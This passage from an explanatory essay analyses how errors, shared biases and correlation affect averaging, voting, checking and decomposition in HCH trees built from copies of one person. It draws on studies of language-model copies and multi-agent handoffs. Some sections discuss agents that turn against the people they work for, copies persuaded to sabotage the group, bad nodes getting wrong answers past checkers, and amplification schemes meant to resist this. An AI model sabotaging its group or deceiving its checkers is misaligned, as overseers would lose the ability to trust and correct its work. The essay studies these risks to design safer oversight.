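Here *b* is the common bias, *t* the personal bias and *e* the noise. Personal bias has mean zero and variance τ² across people, and noise has mean zero and variance σ² across answers. Personal biases are independent between people, and noise is independent between answers. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, divides the errors of interviewers, reviewers and other judges in much the same way.

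Averaging leaves *b* as it is. The variance of the average of several independent quantities is their variance divided by their number. There are *m* personal biases and *mk* separate accidents, so the expected squared error of the overall mean is

*b*² + τ²/*m* + σ²/(*mk*).

Adding copies of the same person increases *k*, which shrinks only the last term. Adding more people increases *m*, which shrinks the last two terms but doesn't change the first.

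In an invented example, people overestimate the duration of a long, unfamiliar journey by 10 minutes on average (*b* = 10). Personal bias and noise each have a standard deviation of 20 minutes (τ = σ = 20).

| Who answers | Common bias | Personal bias | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, once | 100 | 400 | 400 | 900 |
| 100 copies of one person | 100 | 400 | 4 | 504 |
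| Ten people, ten times each | 100 | 40 | 4 | 144 |
| 100 people, once each | 100 | 4 | 4 | 108 |

A single answer is typically off by 30 minutes, the average of 100 copies by about 22, and the average of 100 people by a little over 10. The expected squared error never falls below 100, because adding more people doesn't reduce the 10-minute overestimate they share.

These numbers fit the diversity prediction theorem. An individual answer has an expected squared error of 900 in every row, so averaging must reduce the expected squared error by the expected spread, which is 396 for the 100 copies and 792 for the 100 people. Here more spread means less error, because the extra spread comes from people who are as accurate as Hugh but have different biases.

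By contrast, making the copies noisier increases their disagreement but makes the group slightly less accurate. If the standard deviation of their noise doubles to 40, the spread of 100 copies rises from 396 to 1,584. An individual's expected squared error rises by slightly more, from 900 to 2,100, and the group's error rises from 504 to 516.

Most of the benefit of copying one person also comes from the first few copies. With *k* copies, the expected error is 500 + 400/*k*, or 540 for ten copies and 504 for a hundred. Two different people who answer once each reach 100 + 200 + 200 = 500, the same as an unlimited number of copies. Under this formula, the two are equal whenever personal bias and noise have equal variance, and two people do better if personal bias has the larger variance. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*,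 found a similar pattern in real guesses, where the average of many estimates from one person was hardly ever better than the average of two estimates from different people.

### Choosing the template

All these figures are averages over who happens to become the template. Once somebody has chosen a particular person, the expected squared error of *k* copies is

(*b* + *t*)² + σ²/*k*,

where *t* is that person's own bias. If the template tends to guess 10 minutes less than other people do, this exactly offsets the common bias of 10 minutes, and 100 copies have an expected error of only 4. They easily beat 100 different people, with their 108. If the template tends to guess 20 minutes more than others, the 100 copies have an expected error of 904, which is no better than a single answer from a person picked at random.

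If personal biases follow a bell curve, about 35 percent of possible templates would do better as 100 copies than a crowd of 100 different people. So copies of one well-chosen person may do better than a crowd, even though crowds generally have the advantage. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) allows for this by comparing a crowd with one member picked at random, using any set of probabilities, so some members can be more likely to be picked than others.

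Finding the right person to copy is hard. A single accurate answer may be luck, and a person whose low guesses offset the bias everyone shares on travel times may have no such advantage on the cost of glasses. Choosing a good template requires a record of many answers to the kind of question the tree will face, together with the true values. Where such a record exists, using it to choose the template seems more worthwhile than adding copies. In this example, the choice of template can change the expected error by hundreds, while going from 100 copies to a billion reduces it by 4.

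### Averaging thousands of answers from the same AI

Researchers can test the averaging of copies directly with AI models, because they can run the same model on the same question as often as they like. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had each of 15 models answer each of 529 Fermi questions about 350 times. These questions ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The researchers measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1, and they averaged the answers on the same scale.

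Each error is the sum of the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and the remaining noise. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7 percent across the models, and by 5.4 percent at best. If the answers had been just as far off but equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 percent. The noise in one answer was practically unrelated to the noise in another on the same question, so averaging helped little because of the large bias the copies shared.

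Replacing the mean with the median doesn't remove the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that this error passes unchanged through any rule whose result shifts by the same amount as its inputs, including the median and a mean that leaves out extreme answers. If all of Hugh's copies add 15 minutes to their estimates, the median is 15 minutes higher too.

They also tried to make the copies disagree more by raising the sampling temperature for four of the models, which makes a model's choice of words more random. The typical range of answers within a team of ten more than quadrupled, but the team's error changed by about 1 percent at most, as the formula predicts for copies that are merely noisier.

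When copies of a model in teams of five saw one another's answers and revised their own, the typical range of answers shrank by 93 percent after two rounds, while the error they shared barely changed. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) gives the general rule that, for squared errors, the change in average individual error equals the change in the error of the group's mean plus the change in spread. People who merely move toward that mean therefore become more accurate on average, even though the mean itself is no more accurate.

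Feedback from true answers helped slightly. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared each model's estimates with the truth on nine tenths of the questions and used the pattern to correct the rest. With this correction, the error of a team of thirty was 4.3 percent lower than that of a single uncorrected answer, compared with 1.5 percent lower without it. The correction removed the model's overall tendency to guess too high but not the errors particular to each question. Hugh could likewise learn from a log of past trips to subtract 15 minutes from every estimate, but he couldn't learn from it that he misjudges a road he has never driven.

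The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with their extended reasoning modes switched off, so they were far weaker than today's best systems. Copies of a stronger model may share much less bias. Their answers would then be better before averaging, but the gain from averaging would still depend on how much of the remaining error is noise.

### The effective number of voters

A common way to express the cost of shared errors is to ask how many independent people a group is worth. Suppose that *n* estimates all have the same error variance *v*, and that any two errors have correlation ρ, which makes their covariance ρ*v*. The mean of the estimates then has variance

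*v*/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) · ρ*v* = *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

The mean of *N* independent estimates would have variance *v*/*N*. Setting the two equal and solving for *N* gives the effective number of voters:

*N* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The effective group size *N* falls from *n* when ρ = 0 to 1 when ρ = 1. For values of ρ in between, *N* rises with *n* but never exceeds 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.1 limits even an infinite group to the equivalent of ten independent people. In Arbuzov's example, twelve judges with very similar training have biases with a correlation of 0.9, so they remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges. Averaging does reduce their separate noise, to 0.29 of one judge's. The panel's verdicts are therefore much more consistent than one member's but almost as biased.

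In the journey example, copies of a randomly chosen person share the personal bias but not the noise. The correlation between their errors is τ²/(τ² + σ²) = 400/800 = 0.5, so the average of any number of copies is no more accurate than the average of two independently chosen people. Averaging a hundred copies is equivalent to averaging 1.98 such people.

The effective number leaves out the common bias, because a constant error adds nothing to the variance. The 100 different people in the example have uncorrelated errors and count as 100 voters, yet 100 of their 108 points of squared error come from their shared bias.

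The correlation between copies' errors also depends on what varies in the measurement. With Hugh as the template and one fixed question, his copies' errors are uncorrelated, because his bias is constant and only noise varies. Across different possible templates, the correlation is 0.5. Across many questions, the bias also varies, which makes the errors correlated again. This is why Fortuna and Bertalanič could find unrelated noise on each question and still estimate that thirty answers were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones. Anyone who quotes an effective number of independent answers should therefore state what varied.

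### Why the effective number can't predict a vote

For yes-or-no answers, the effective number describes how much the share of right votes varies from question to question, not how often most votes are right. This is why Hugh and Ruth could have nearly equal error correlations but perform so differently in large votes, although Ruth was also more competent on average.

Two other templates, Nora and Carl, match on average competence as well. Nora is always right on half of all questions and right with probability 0.6 on the other half. Carl is right with probability 0.9 on 80 percent of questions and with probability 0.4 on the remaining 20 percent. Both have an average competence of 0.8. The variance of their competence is the same too:

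- Nora: 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04
- Carl: 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04

Dividing by 0.8 × 0.2 gives an error correlation of 0.25 in both cases, so any number of copies of either person is equivalent to at most four independent voters. Four independent voters with a competence of 0.8 would be right about 90 percent of the time if a coin toss settled their ties, but neither group of copies behaves like that. The two groups also differ from each other, entirely because of their shares of misleading questions. Nora faces none, so a majority of 101 of her copies is right about 99 percent of the time, and larger groups approach certainty. Carl is misled by one question in five. A majority of five of his copies is right about 86 percent of the time, but larger groups do worse, and a majority of 101 is right only about 80 percent of the time, no more often than Carl alone.

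Wood and colleagues found that when answers are either right or wrong, the effect of disagreement depends on what the right answers are. If 30 percent of the copies disagree with the majority on a question, voting lowers the error rate from 30 percent to zero when the majority is right and raises it from 70 percent to 100 percent when the majority is wrong, and nobody can tell from the votes alone which has happened.

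## Trees that divide a question instead of voting on it

Votes and averages need several answers to the same question, but most nodes in an HCH tree work on different questions. The results about majorities therefore don't carry over directly to a tree that mainly divides questions into parts.

In such a tree, what matters is how a mistake in one node affects the answer at the top. Some mistakes don't change it. If node A in the eye-surgery tree puts the savings from glasses at $1,800 instead of $2,000, the top node still decides against surgery. But in a long calculation, one wrong step can make every later step wrong. Engineers call a system that fails when any part fails a series system, and one that works as long as any part works a parallel system.

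### How errors pile up with depth

Aksu worked out what happens to a tree in which every node has to be right and nobody corrects anything. Each node splits its question into *b* sub-questions, and the splitting continues for *d* levels. A node at the bottom is right with probability *p*. A node higher up combines its answers correctly with probability *c*, provided they are all right. If errors are independent, the probability *r*(*d*) that the whole tree is right follows the recurrence

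*r*(0) = *p*,  *r*(*d*) = *c* · *r*(*d* − 1)<sup>*b*</sup>,

because the combining step and all *b* subtrees have to succeed. If *c* equals *p*, this is just *p* multiplied by itself once for every node in the tree.

In Aksu's example, each node asks three sub-questions, *p* is 0.55 and *c* is 0.9. The tree is right with probability 0.15 at depth one, 0.003 at depth two and less than one in ten million at depth three. Nodes that barely beat a coin toss may seem an unfair test, but much better ones only delay the collapse. Suppose every node is right 99 percent of the time and asks ten sub-questions:

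| Levels below the top | Nodes | Probability that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 111 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 0.00001 |

The ten-level tree that Christiano discussed has 1.1 billion nodes. For a 99 percent chance that all of them are right, each could make only about one mistake in 110 billion questions.

This is too pessimistic for most real trees, because some nodes don't matter and others catch mistakes. In the chess tree, white can force a win if at least one move leads to a won position. If three moves lead to one, a copy who overlooks one of them doesn't change the answer. But if none does, a single false report of a winning move makes the answer wrong. So whether the tree can tolerate a mistake may depend on the right answer.

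### When it helps to fail together

Suppose a tree has 100 nodes that all have to be right, and each is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the tree succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent.

Now suppose all the errors have a single cause. On one occasion in a hundred, the copies all start with a migraine and get everything wrong, and otherwise they get everything right. Each node is still wrong 1 percent of the time, but the tree now succeeds 99 percent of the time. When one node's failure makes the whole tree fail, the tree succeeds more often if the nodes fail together.

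The opposite is true when copies back one another up. For two nodes that are right with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, let *C* be the covariance of their successes, which is positive if they tend to succeed together. Then

- P(both right) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *C*
- P(both wrong) = (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) + *C*

The first line is the definition of covariance. The second follows because P(both wrong) equals 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> + P(both right). A positive *C* therefore raises both probabilities by the same amount. This makes the tree more reliable if both nodes have to be right, and less reliable if only one does.

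Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, proved the corresponding inequalities for any number of parts. They called a set of parts associated if any two measures of the set's performance have a covariance of at least zero, as long as neither measure ever falls when a part improves. Associated parts are at least as likely to all work, and at least as likely to all fail, as they would be if they were independent. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, lecture slides from the University of Oslo, explain that wrongly assuming independence leads people to underestimate the reliability of a series system and overestimate that of a parallel one. For systems that mix the two, as most do, they conclude that the error could go in either direction.

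Copies of Hugh meet the condition if whatever they share makes them all better or all worse, as a good night's sleep might. They may not meet it if a shared trait helps on some questions and hurts on others. Hugh's caution might lead him to overestimate how long a drive will take but also help him spot a fraudulent email. His errors on those two questions would tend to occur on different occasions, so a tree that needed both answers would be right less often than if the errors were independent.

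The correlation between each pair of nodes isn't enough to predict the result either. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes two systems of three parts each. In both systems, each part works 60 percent of the time, and any two parts work at the same time 46.5 percent of the time. Yet all three work at the same time 39 percent of the time in one system and 33 percent in the other.

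### What tripling every node achieves

An obvious way to raise the 37 percent is to put every question to three copies and pass up the majority answer. A group of three is wrong if at least two of its members are, which for independent errors has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. All 100 groups are then right with probability 0.9997<sup>100</sup>, about 97 percent. If a migraine causes all the errors, the three copies are wrong together, so the tree is right 99 percent of the time with or without the extra copies.

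There is another possibility, which seems closer to what copies of a careful person would face. Hugh may have a hundred unrelated misconceptions instead of one bad day. He misunderstands how glare works, and he also misremembers the price of lenses. Each mistake affects every copy who gets that question but has no bearing on the other questions. If one question in a hundred is a trap of this kind, the three versions of the tree compare as follows:

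| Cause of errors | One copy per question | Three copies per question |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accidents in each copy | 37% | 97% |
| A separate misconception for each trap question | 37% | 37% |
| One cause for the whole tree | 99% | 99% |

In the middle row, Hugh's errors are independent across questions, where it would help if they coincided, and identical within each group of three, where it would help if they didn't.

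The 99 percent in the last row is an average over occasions, but if the shared cause is a permanent prejudice, the tree will fail every time on the topics that bring it out. Failures from a shared cause are also harder to spot. With independent errors, a failed tree has on average 1.6 wrong nodes among its 100, so the other answers may well contradict the wrong ones. When a shared cause acts, every answer is wrong, and the answers may be fully consistent with one another.

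Bhardwaj and colleagues found both effects in an experiment with AI models. In their main test, one AI agent handed its work to another on 18,000 tasks scored by fixed rules. When both agents were copies of a small model from Mistral, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed. Each agent succeeded on about 61 percent of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would succeed on 37 percent, but the measured overlap implies about 59 percent.

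The same overlap means that backup copies help very little. If three such agents failed independently, their majority vote would fail 34 percent of the time. With the measured overlap, Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate about 37 percent, compared with 39 percent for a single agent. They offer this only as an illustration, because data on pairs don't determine how three agents behave together.

Steps in a chain can make correlated errors because one depends on another's output, even when different minds perform them. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied AI systems that first classify network traffic and then identify the kind of attack. When the first answer determined which options were available in the second step, the errors were almost perfectly correlated. With an independent second task, the average correlation was 0.30.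 Similarly, if node B misreads its question and asks about the wrong operation, B1 and B2 will both send back useless answers even if they read their sources flawlessly, and replacing the two with other people wouldn't help.

### Reliability amplification

A tree of fallible nodes needs some way to repair errors before they spread. In 2016, Christiano proposed doing this with reliability amplification, which combines several copies of an agent into a group that fails less often than one copy. He was mainly worried about agents that occasionally turn against the people they work for, but a similar calculation applies to honest mistakes.

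The scheme uses three agents, each with a small probability ε of being bad. They talk, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal they approve of. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If all three agents are good, so is the result. If two or more are bad, the group fails, but the probability of this is only about 3ε², or 3 in 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

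Most of the danger comes from groups with exactly one bad agent, which occur with probability about 3ε. If such a group picked a proposal at random, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would stay at about ε. The scheme helps only to the extent that good agents can recognize good proposals. If they always can, the failure rate falls from ε to the order of ε². If they are only somewhat better than chance, it falls by less, and the group has to repeat the procedure to get a large improvement.

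A tree would alternate between this step and decomposition. Suppose each round first replaces every agent with a group of three, in which a good majority always prevails, and then builds a new agent that depends on ten of these groups. Starting from a failure rate of 1 percent, the rate falls to 0.3 percent after one round and 0.03 percent after two. Starting from 5 percent, it rises to 7 percent and then 13 percent. If the starting rate is below about 3.5 percent, the tree can become more reliable as it grows.

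Copying a calculation three times and taking the majority is a standard technique in computing, but Christiano listed several reasons why deliberation is harder:

- Computers that work correctly all get the same number, whereas an open question may have many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good agents can't recognize one another's answers as good, nothing can get the error rate below 1 percent.
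- A good first step may depend on a plan that only one agent has in mind. The group then has to write a plan that any of them could continue, or it loses its protection as soon as it picks that agent's proposal.
- A bad agent who is much smarter than the others can probably talk them around.
- Time spent criticizing other people's proposals is time not spent on the question.

Copies of one person should find the first problem easier than strangers would, because one copy of Hugh usually finds another copy's reasons convincing. Unfortunately, this also happens when the reasons are wrong.

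A reader of Christiano's proposal objected that it assumes a small probability of failure on every input. On an input where the agent will probably fail, combining agents makes failure more likely, just as a majority vote does on a misleading question. The reader also asked why the agent would have a small probability of failure that doesn't depend on the input. If no input reliably makes the agent go bad, it isn't obvious why it ever would.

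### Ten copies and one persuasive argument

Christiano responded by treating the two kinds of failure as separate problems. As an example of the first, he imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies would rarely include two who felt it on the same day, so reliability amplification could handle it.

But a clever argument might also convince him to sabotage the group, and if ten copies read it, all ten would do so. Christiano used "attack" for any messages that make a person stop cooperating, and "security amplification" for the task of building a group that is harder to attack than its members.

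He hoped that decomposition would keep any one copy from seeing the whole attack. A manipulative ten-page essay may work only on someone who reads all ten pages. If each copy gets just a sentence or a narrow question about it, perhaps no copy sees enough to fall for it. More formally, every question has some level of complexity, and the simplest attack that works on one person has complexity *k<sub>A</sub>*. If the group can break every question into pieces simpler than *k<sub>A</sub>*, only an attack more complex than *k<sub>A</sub>* could work on the group. Building groups out of groups would then raise the required complexity further each time.

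For this to work, Christiano needed all of the following:

- a procedure for breaking questions down
- a suitable measure of complexity
- an argument that every question above some basic level *k*<sub>0</sub> splits into strictly simpler ones
- an argument that questions below *k*<sub>0</sub> are safe
- an argument that a group of cooperative people is itself cooperative

He first tried to measure a question's complexity by how unlikely someone would be to come up with it when asked for a random question. He supposed that half the time, the person would think of a bigger question and pick one of its sub-questions. A sub-question that could belong to many bigger questions is more likely to come up, so it counts as simpler. For example, "When did the Spanish flu happen?" could be part of hundreds of inquiries.

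Suppose each bigger question has 16 sub-questions. Given the bigger question, any particular sub-question then comes up by this route with probability 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. To be simpler than the question it came from, a sub-question must be compatible with at least 32 equally likely bigger questions, which leaves about five bits of uncertainty about its origin. Node C's question, how much Hugh's glasses bother him, might pass this test, but B1's question about complications in the latest clinical trial reveals rather more about its origin. Christiano said that his measure couldn't be quite right.

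He thought it was feasible to test whether simple questions are safe. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and a search could cover 100 million in all. He would have been surprised if that many random questions contained an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt fairly safe at 10<sup>8</sup> questions and quite unsafe at 10<sup>30</sup>, and he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

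Some abilities are lost when the work is split up. If no copy may look at a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the copies may together know no French and have to consult a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss. He hoped that even someone who could answer only the billion most common questions could, with enough copies, work out everything else.

Splitting a question may also protect against ordinary prejudice, but only when the prejudice depends on seeing the whole question. A copy who reads one number from a table has little opportunity to be squeamish about eyes, but a copy who is asked how bad it would be to see halos around headlights has plenty, even though the question is short. The copy at the top who weighs the answers also still knows that they are about eye surgery.

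### Can a copy check a copy?

An uncorrected tree collapses, so much depends on whether one node can catch another's mistakes. Aksu measures a checker by a single ratio, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers divided by the rate at which the checker accepts wrong ones:

Λ = P(accept | right) / P(accept | wrong).

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted answer is right are its original odds multiplied by Λ. If a checker accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, Λ is 4. An answer with even odds of being right then has odds of 4 to 1 after passing the check, which is a probability of 0.8. If Λ is 1, passing the check doesn't change the odds.

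Good checks can make a deep tree reliable. In one of Aksu's examples, each node in a 121-node tree is right with probability 0.55 before checking. Seven independent checks per node, each with a Λ of 4, are enough to make the whole tree right 99 percent of the time.

Copies have trouble providing such checks when they share a blind spot. Suppose Hugh forgets the eight-minute walk from the parking lot and estimates 40 minutes for the trip to the airport. A copy who also forgets the walk may find 40 minutes and 48 minutes equally reasonable. That copy would accept wrong estimates as readily as right ones, so Λ would be 1.

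Checking by a copy can be even worse for yes-or-no questions. The earlier version of Hugh is right with probability 0.8 on 70 percent of questions and 0.2 on the other 30 percent. Suppose a copy of him checks an answer by working out the question again and accepting the answer if the two match. On an easy question, Λ is 0.8/0.2 = 4. On a misleading one, it is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so the copy's approval lowers the probability that the answer is right from 0.20 to about 0.06.

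The table below shows the results across all questions when an answer has to pass several such checks. Whenever a check fails, Hugh starts over with a new answer. The last column replaces the copies with independent checkers who are right 62 percent of the time, which is Hugh's average.

| Checks passed | Λ of the latest copy's check | Right, copies checking | Right, independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
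| 0 | – | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The copies' checks are subject to the same 70 percent limit as their votes. Aksu states the general principle that checkers who all rely on the same evidence can't reach a more reliable decision than the best one that evidence allows. When they only reread it, Λ falls toward 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same complaint about AI systems in which one model, given different prompts, both writes and reviews.

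Still, a copy can be an excellent checker when checking takes a different ability from answering. Hugh may not know how to factor 3,599, but if one copy suggests 59 × 61, any other copy can check it by multiplying. A copy can also look up the real driving time. It therefore seems sensible to design the tree so that answers come with something Hugh can verify, rather than asking more copies whether an answer seems right.

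If a node is trying to get a bad answer accepted, a checker's average record is a poor guide to whether it will catch that answer. Aksu points out that Λ should then be based on the acceptance rate for the most convincing wrong answers, which may be far higher than the rate for ordinary mistakes. A copy of Hugh who has fallen for a bad argument is unusually dangerous because nobody knows better what Hugh finds convincing.

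### Attractors

Even without an attack or a particular wrong answer, a tree of copies may drift into a pattern that keeps itself going. In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a process tends to enter and then stay in. For HCH, an attractor would be a set of messages where a copy who receives one usually writes another from the same set.

For example, Hugh gets a question about the risks of eye surgery that makes him nervous. He asks a copy what the worst possible outcome is. The copy, now nervous too, asks another copy whether there are any rarer and worse outcomes. Alarm can also grow as answers return up the tree, with each copy reading alarming answers and writing a slightly more alarming summary.

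A highly specific message that hypnotized people into passing it on word for word would be a poor attractor, because one small copying mistake might break it. In a lasting attractor, if a message strays a little from the pattern, the reader's own habits should pull the next one back. The most durable attractors would therefore probably look like exaggerated forms of ordinary human tendencies, such as worry, flattery or caution.

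In a mixed group, a calm reader might break the pattern, but in HCH every reader is the same person and has the habit that produced the message. Suppose the pattern starts with probability 2 percent at each level where it is absent, and breaks with probability 20 percent at each level where it is present. After ten levels, about 8 percent of chains have the pattern, and the share levels off at about 9 percent. If copies break the pattern only 1 percent of the time, the share is about 18 percent after ten levels and eventually approaches two thirds. An attempt to be open-minded can also lead to this pattern. If Hugh tells his copies to search widely for arguments that would change his mind, the arguments that reach him will be the ones most likely to be passed on by a long series of Hughs.

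The argument is speculative, because nobody has run a deep tree of human copies. Attractors could also be good, if careful answers encourage careful answers. One reply is that ordinary thinking has the same problem, since a person who works on a question for years also passes thoughts from one day to the next and may get stuck in the same habits of thought. If copies of a group of researchers are bound to go wrong, the researchers themselves may be too. But the researchers talk to people who don't share their habits, and they remember far more of yesterday than fits into a message, while Hugh's copies have only the message and can consult only other copies of Hugh.

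## Why shared prejudices do not cancel, and what agreement among copies shows

Suppose Hugh has been a landlord for twenty years and tends to take landlords' side. His tree has to decide whether a landlord may keep a tenant's $900 deposit because of a stain on the carpet. The argument against leaving this to copies of Hugh has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Combining answers removes an error only if other answers err in the opposite direction.
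2. A prejudice always pushes in the same direction.
3. Every node has the template's prejudice.
4. Adding nodes therefore can't remove the prejudice from the final answer, and only makes its effect more certain.

The argument is broadly right, but every premise has exceptions.

The first premise holds for averages, but a shared prejudice changes the result of a large majority vote only if it makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the tenant is in the right, and an impartial Hugh would see this 80 percent of the time. If his sympathy for landlords lowers that to 60 percent, a large vote among his copies will still go to the tenant. If it lowers it to 45 percent, the vote will go to the landlord.

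A bias with a fixed direction can also leave a comparison unaffected. Say Hugh thinks everything costs 20 percent more than it does. One copy estimates that repairing the carpet costs $600 (really $500), and another estimates that a new carpet costs $660 (really $550). The tree still reaches the right answer, that the repair is cheaper. If somebody with accurate prices had estimated the new carpet at $550, the tree would have wrongly picked the new carpet as cheaper. Two biases in one person can also offset each other. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett mentions a math student who regularly makes two errors that cancel out, and who may score as well as a student who makes none.

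Hugh's sympathy for landlords doesn't cancel like this because it favors one side throughout. He thinks the stain is bigger, the carpet newer and the tenant less honest than they are, and each mistake helps the landlord.

Every copy has Hugh's prejudice, but it doesn't affect every answer. It can sway a copy who judges whether the tenant's story is believable, but not one who looks up the price of carpet. Suppose the verdict rests on ten pieces of evidence, and the prejudice makes each look 1.2 times as favorable to the landlord as it is. No single copy would seem unfair. But the odds multiply, and 1.2<sup>10</sup> is about 6.2, so the tree would be 86 percent sure the landlord is right in a case that should be a toss-up. If the prejudice affects only three of the ten pieces, the factor is about 1.7 and the tree is 63 percent sure. Having a hundred copies assess each piece of evidence would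 not change either figure.

### Prejudice before the verdict

The top node chooses the sub-questions. Hugh asks how large the stain is, what a new carpet costs and what the lease says about damage. It may not occur to him to ask how old the carpet was. If he doesn't ask, and the carpet was due for replacement anyway, the landlord lost almost nothing and the tree's answer will be too high, even if every node answers its own question correctly.

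*Experts* (Goldman 2001), a paper on how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, describes something similar in academic fields. Feminist philosophers of knowledge have argued that when a field leaves out certain viewpoints, its members may fail to gather some kinds of evidence or to see why that evidence matters.

Prejudice also affects whose testimony a node believes. The tenant says the stain was there on the first day, and the landlord says it wasn't. One copy of Hugh wants a photograph from the tenant but takes the landlord's word. The copy then reports "no evidence of an earlier stain", and the node above can't tell from this that the copy held the two people to different standards.

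The decision to stop asking may do the most damage, because it can make a tree unreliable even when every other node is fair. Suppose again that the tenant is in the right, and that each copy who reviews the case sees this with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Only the copy at the top node is prejudiced. He accepts a verdict for the landlord, but after a verdict for the tenant he asks another copy to review the case, up to three reviews in all. The tenant wins only if all three copies decide for the tenant, which has probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. The tree is therefore wrong 49 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single copy and about 10 percent for a majority of three. With up to ten reviews, it is wrong 89 percent of the time. Hugh could prevent this by fixing the number of reviews in advance, but he'd have to realize that he needs such a rule.

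It's often hard to tell from the outside at which of these points a bias entered. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations and 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The companies' researchers may have interpreted their data too favorably, or the companies may have chosen to fund studies that were likely to go well, and the percentages alone don't show which.

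### What agreement is worth

Goldman asks what a layperson should make of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. He describes the followers as intellectually "merely his clones". They are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, yet it seems absurd to count their agreement as additional support for his views.

Bayes' rule explains why. Let X and Y stand for two experts each accepting some claim H. To update on both opinions, the layperson multiplies the odds of H by

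P(X | H)/P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H)/P(Y | X and not H).

The first ratio measures the value of the first expert's opinion, and the second measures what the other expert's agreement adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether H is true or false, so both probabilities in the second ratio are 1 and the agreement adds nothing. A follower who agrees only 40 percent of the time also adds nothing, as long as that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

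If a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and each voter is right 80 percent of the time, one yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three independent yes votes multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, which gives 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5 percent. Three yes votes from identical copies of one voter give 4 to 1, the same as the first copy alone.

Goldman's followers get their opinions from the guru, whereas the nodes who answer the same question in an HCH tree never hear from one another. Barnett argues that this difference does not matter. In one example, millions of people judge a chick's sex by its strut, and a woman named Dawn judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says the chick is female and the millions say it is male. Even if the millions have never met, an onlooker should consider the two answers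 equally likely, because anyone could have predicted that all users of one method would agree. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds no evidence if someone who knew the earlier opinions could have predicted it with certainty.

So the value of agreement depends on what the person counting the votes knows. Someone who receives three matching reports without knowing that they all come from copies of Hugh might reasonably conclude that the odds are 64 to 1, so each report from a tree should probably include its author's name.

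Jennifer Lackey argued in a 2013 chapter, to which Barnett's paper responds, that dependent opinions can still count as additional evidence. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam but thinks about it first. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence, because Chad is watching for reasons to reject the answer. Barnett agrees that Chad's answer counts, but only if the checking could have led him to change it. Say Beth is right 80 percent of the time, and Chad catches half of her mistakes and never rejects a right answer. His agreement is then twice as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, so it raises the odds that she is right from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. If Chad never changes a copied answer, the odds stay at 4 to 1. A copy of Hugh who checks another copy's verdict on the deposit is probably closer to the Chad who never changes an answer, at least where sympathy for landlords is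 the problem.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Following a leader does seem to carry information in at least one kind of case. If Chad checks how good Beth is at logic before copying her in an exam, his copying shows that he judged her to be good at it. Barnett replies that the information comes from Chad's favorable opinion of Beth, which would be just as informative if Chad were ill and missed the exam. Copies of Hugh can't add weight in this way, because none of them chose to be Hugh after assessing several people.

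Real copies may vary slightly from run to run, so their agreement adds a little evidence. The earlier version of Hugh is misled by three questions in ten. A single answer from him has odds of about 1.6 to 1 of being right, and the odds stay below 7 to 3 however many of his copies agree.

A thousand matching answers do rule out a slip, and they are excellent evidence of what Hugh thinks. If half the copies instead side with the tenant, Hugh's answer on any one day would have been close to a coin toss, which anyone relying on him would want to know.

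### What counts as a moral error

In the deposit case, the copies can be wrong about the lease or the law. But people would also want to ask HCH moral questions, and philosophers disagree about whether those have correct answers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems require some fact that makes one answer correct and that doesn't depend on who takes part in the decision, how they deliberate or how they combine their votes. This fact doesn't have to be a timeless moral truth, so the theorems can still apply if a society constructs its own moral standards, provided it does so before the vote.

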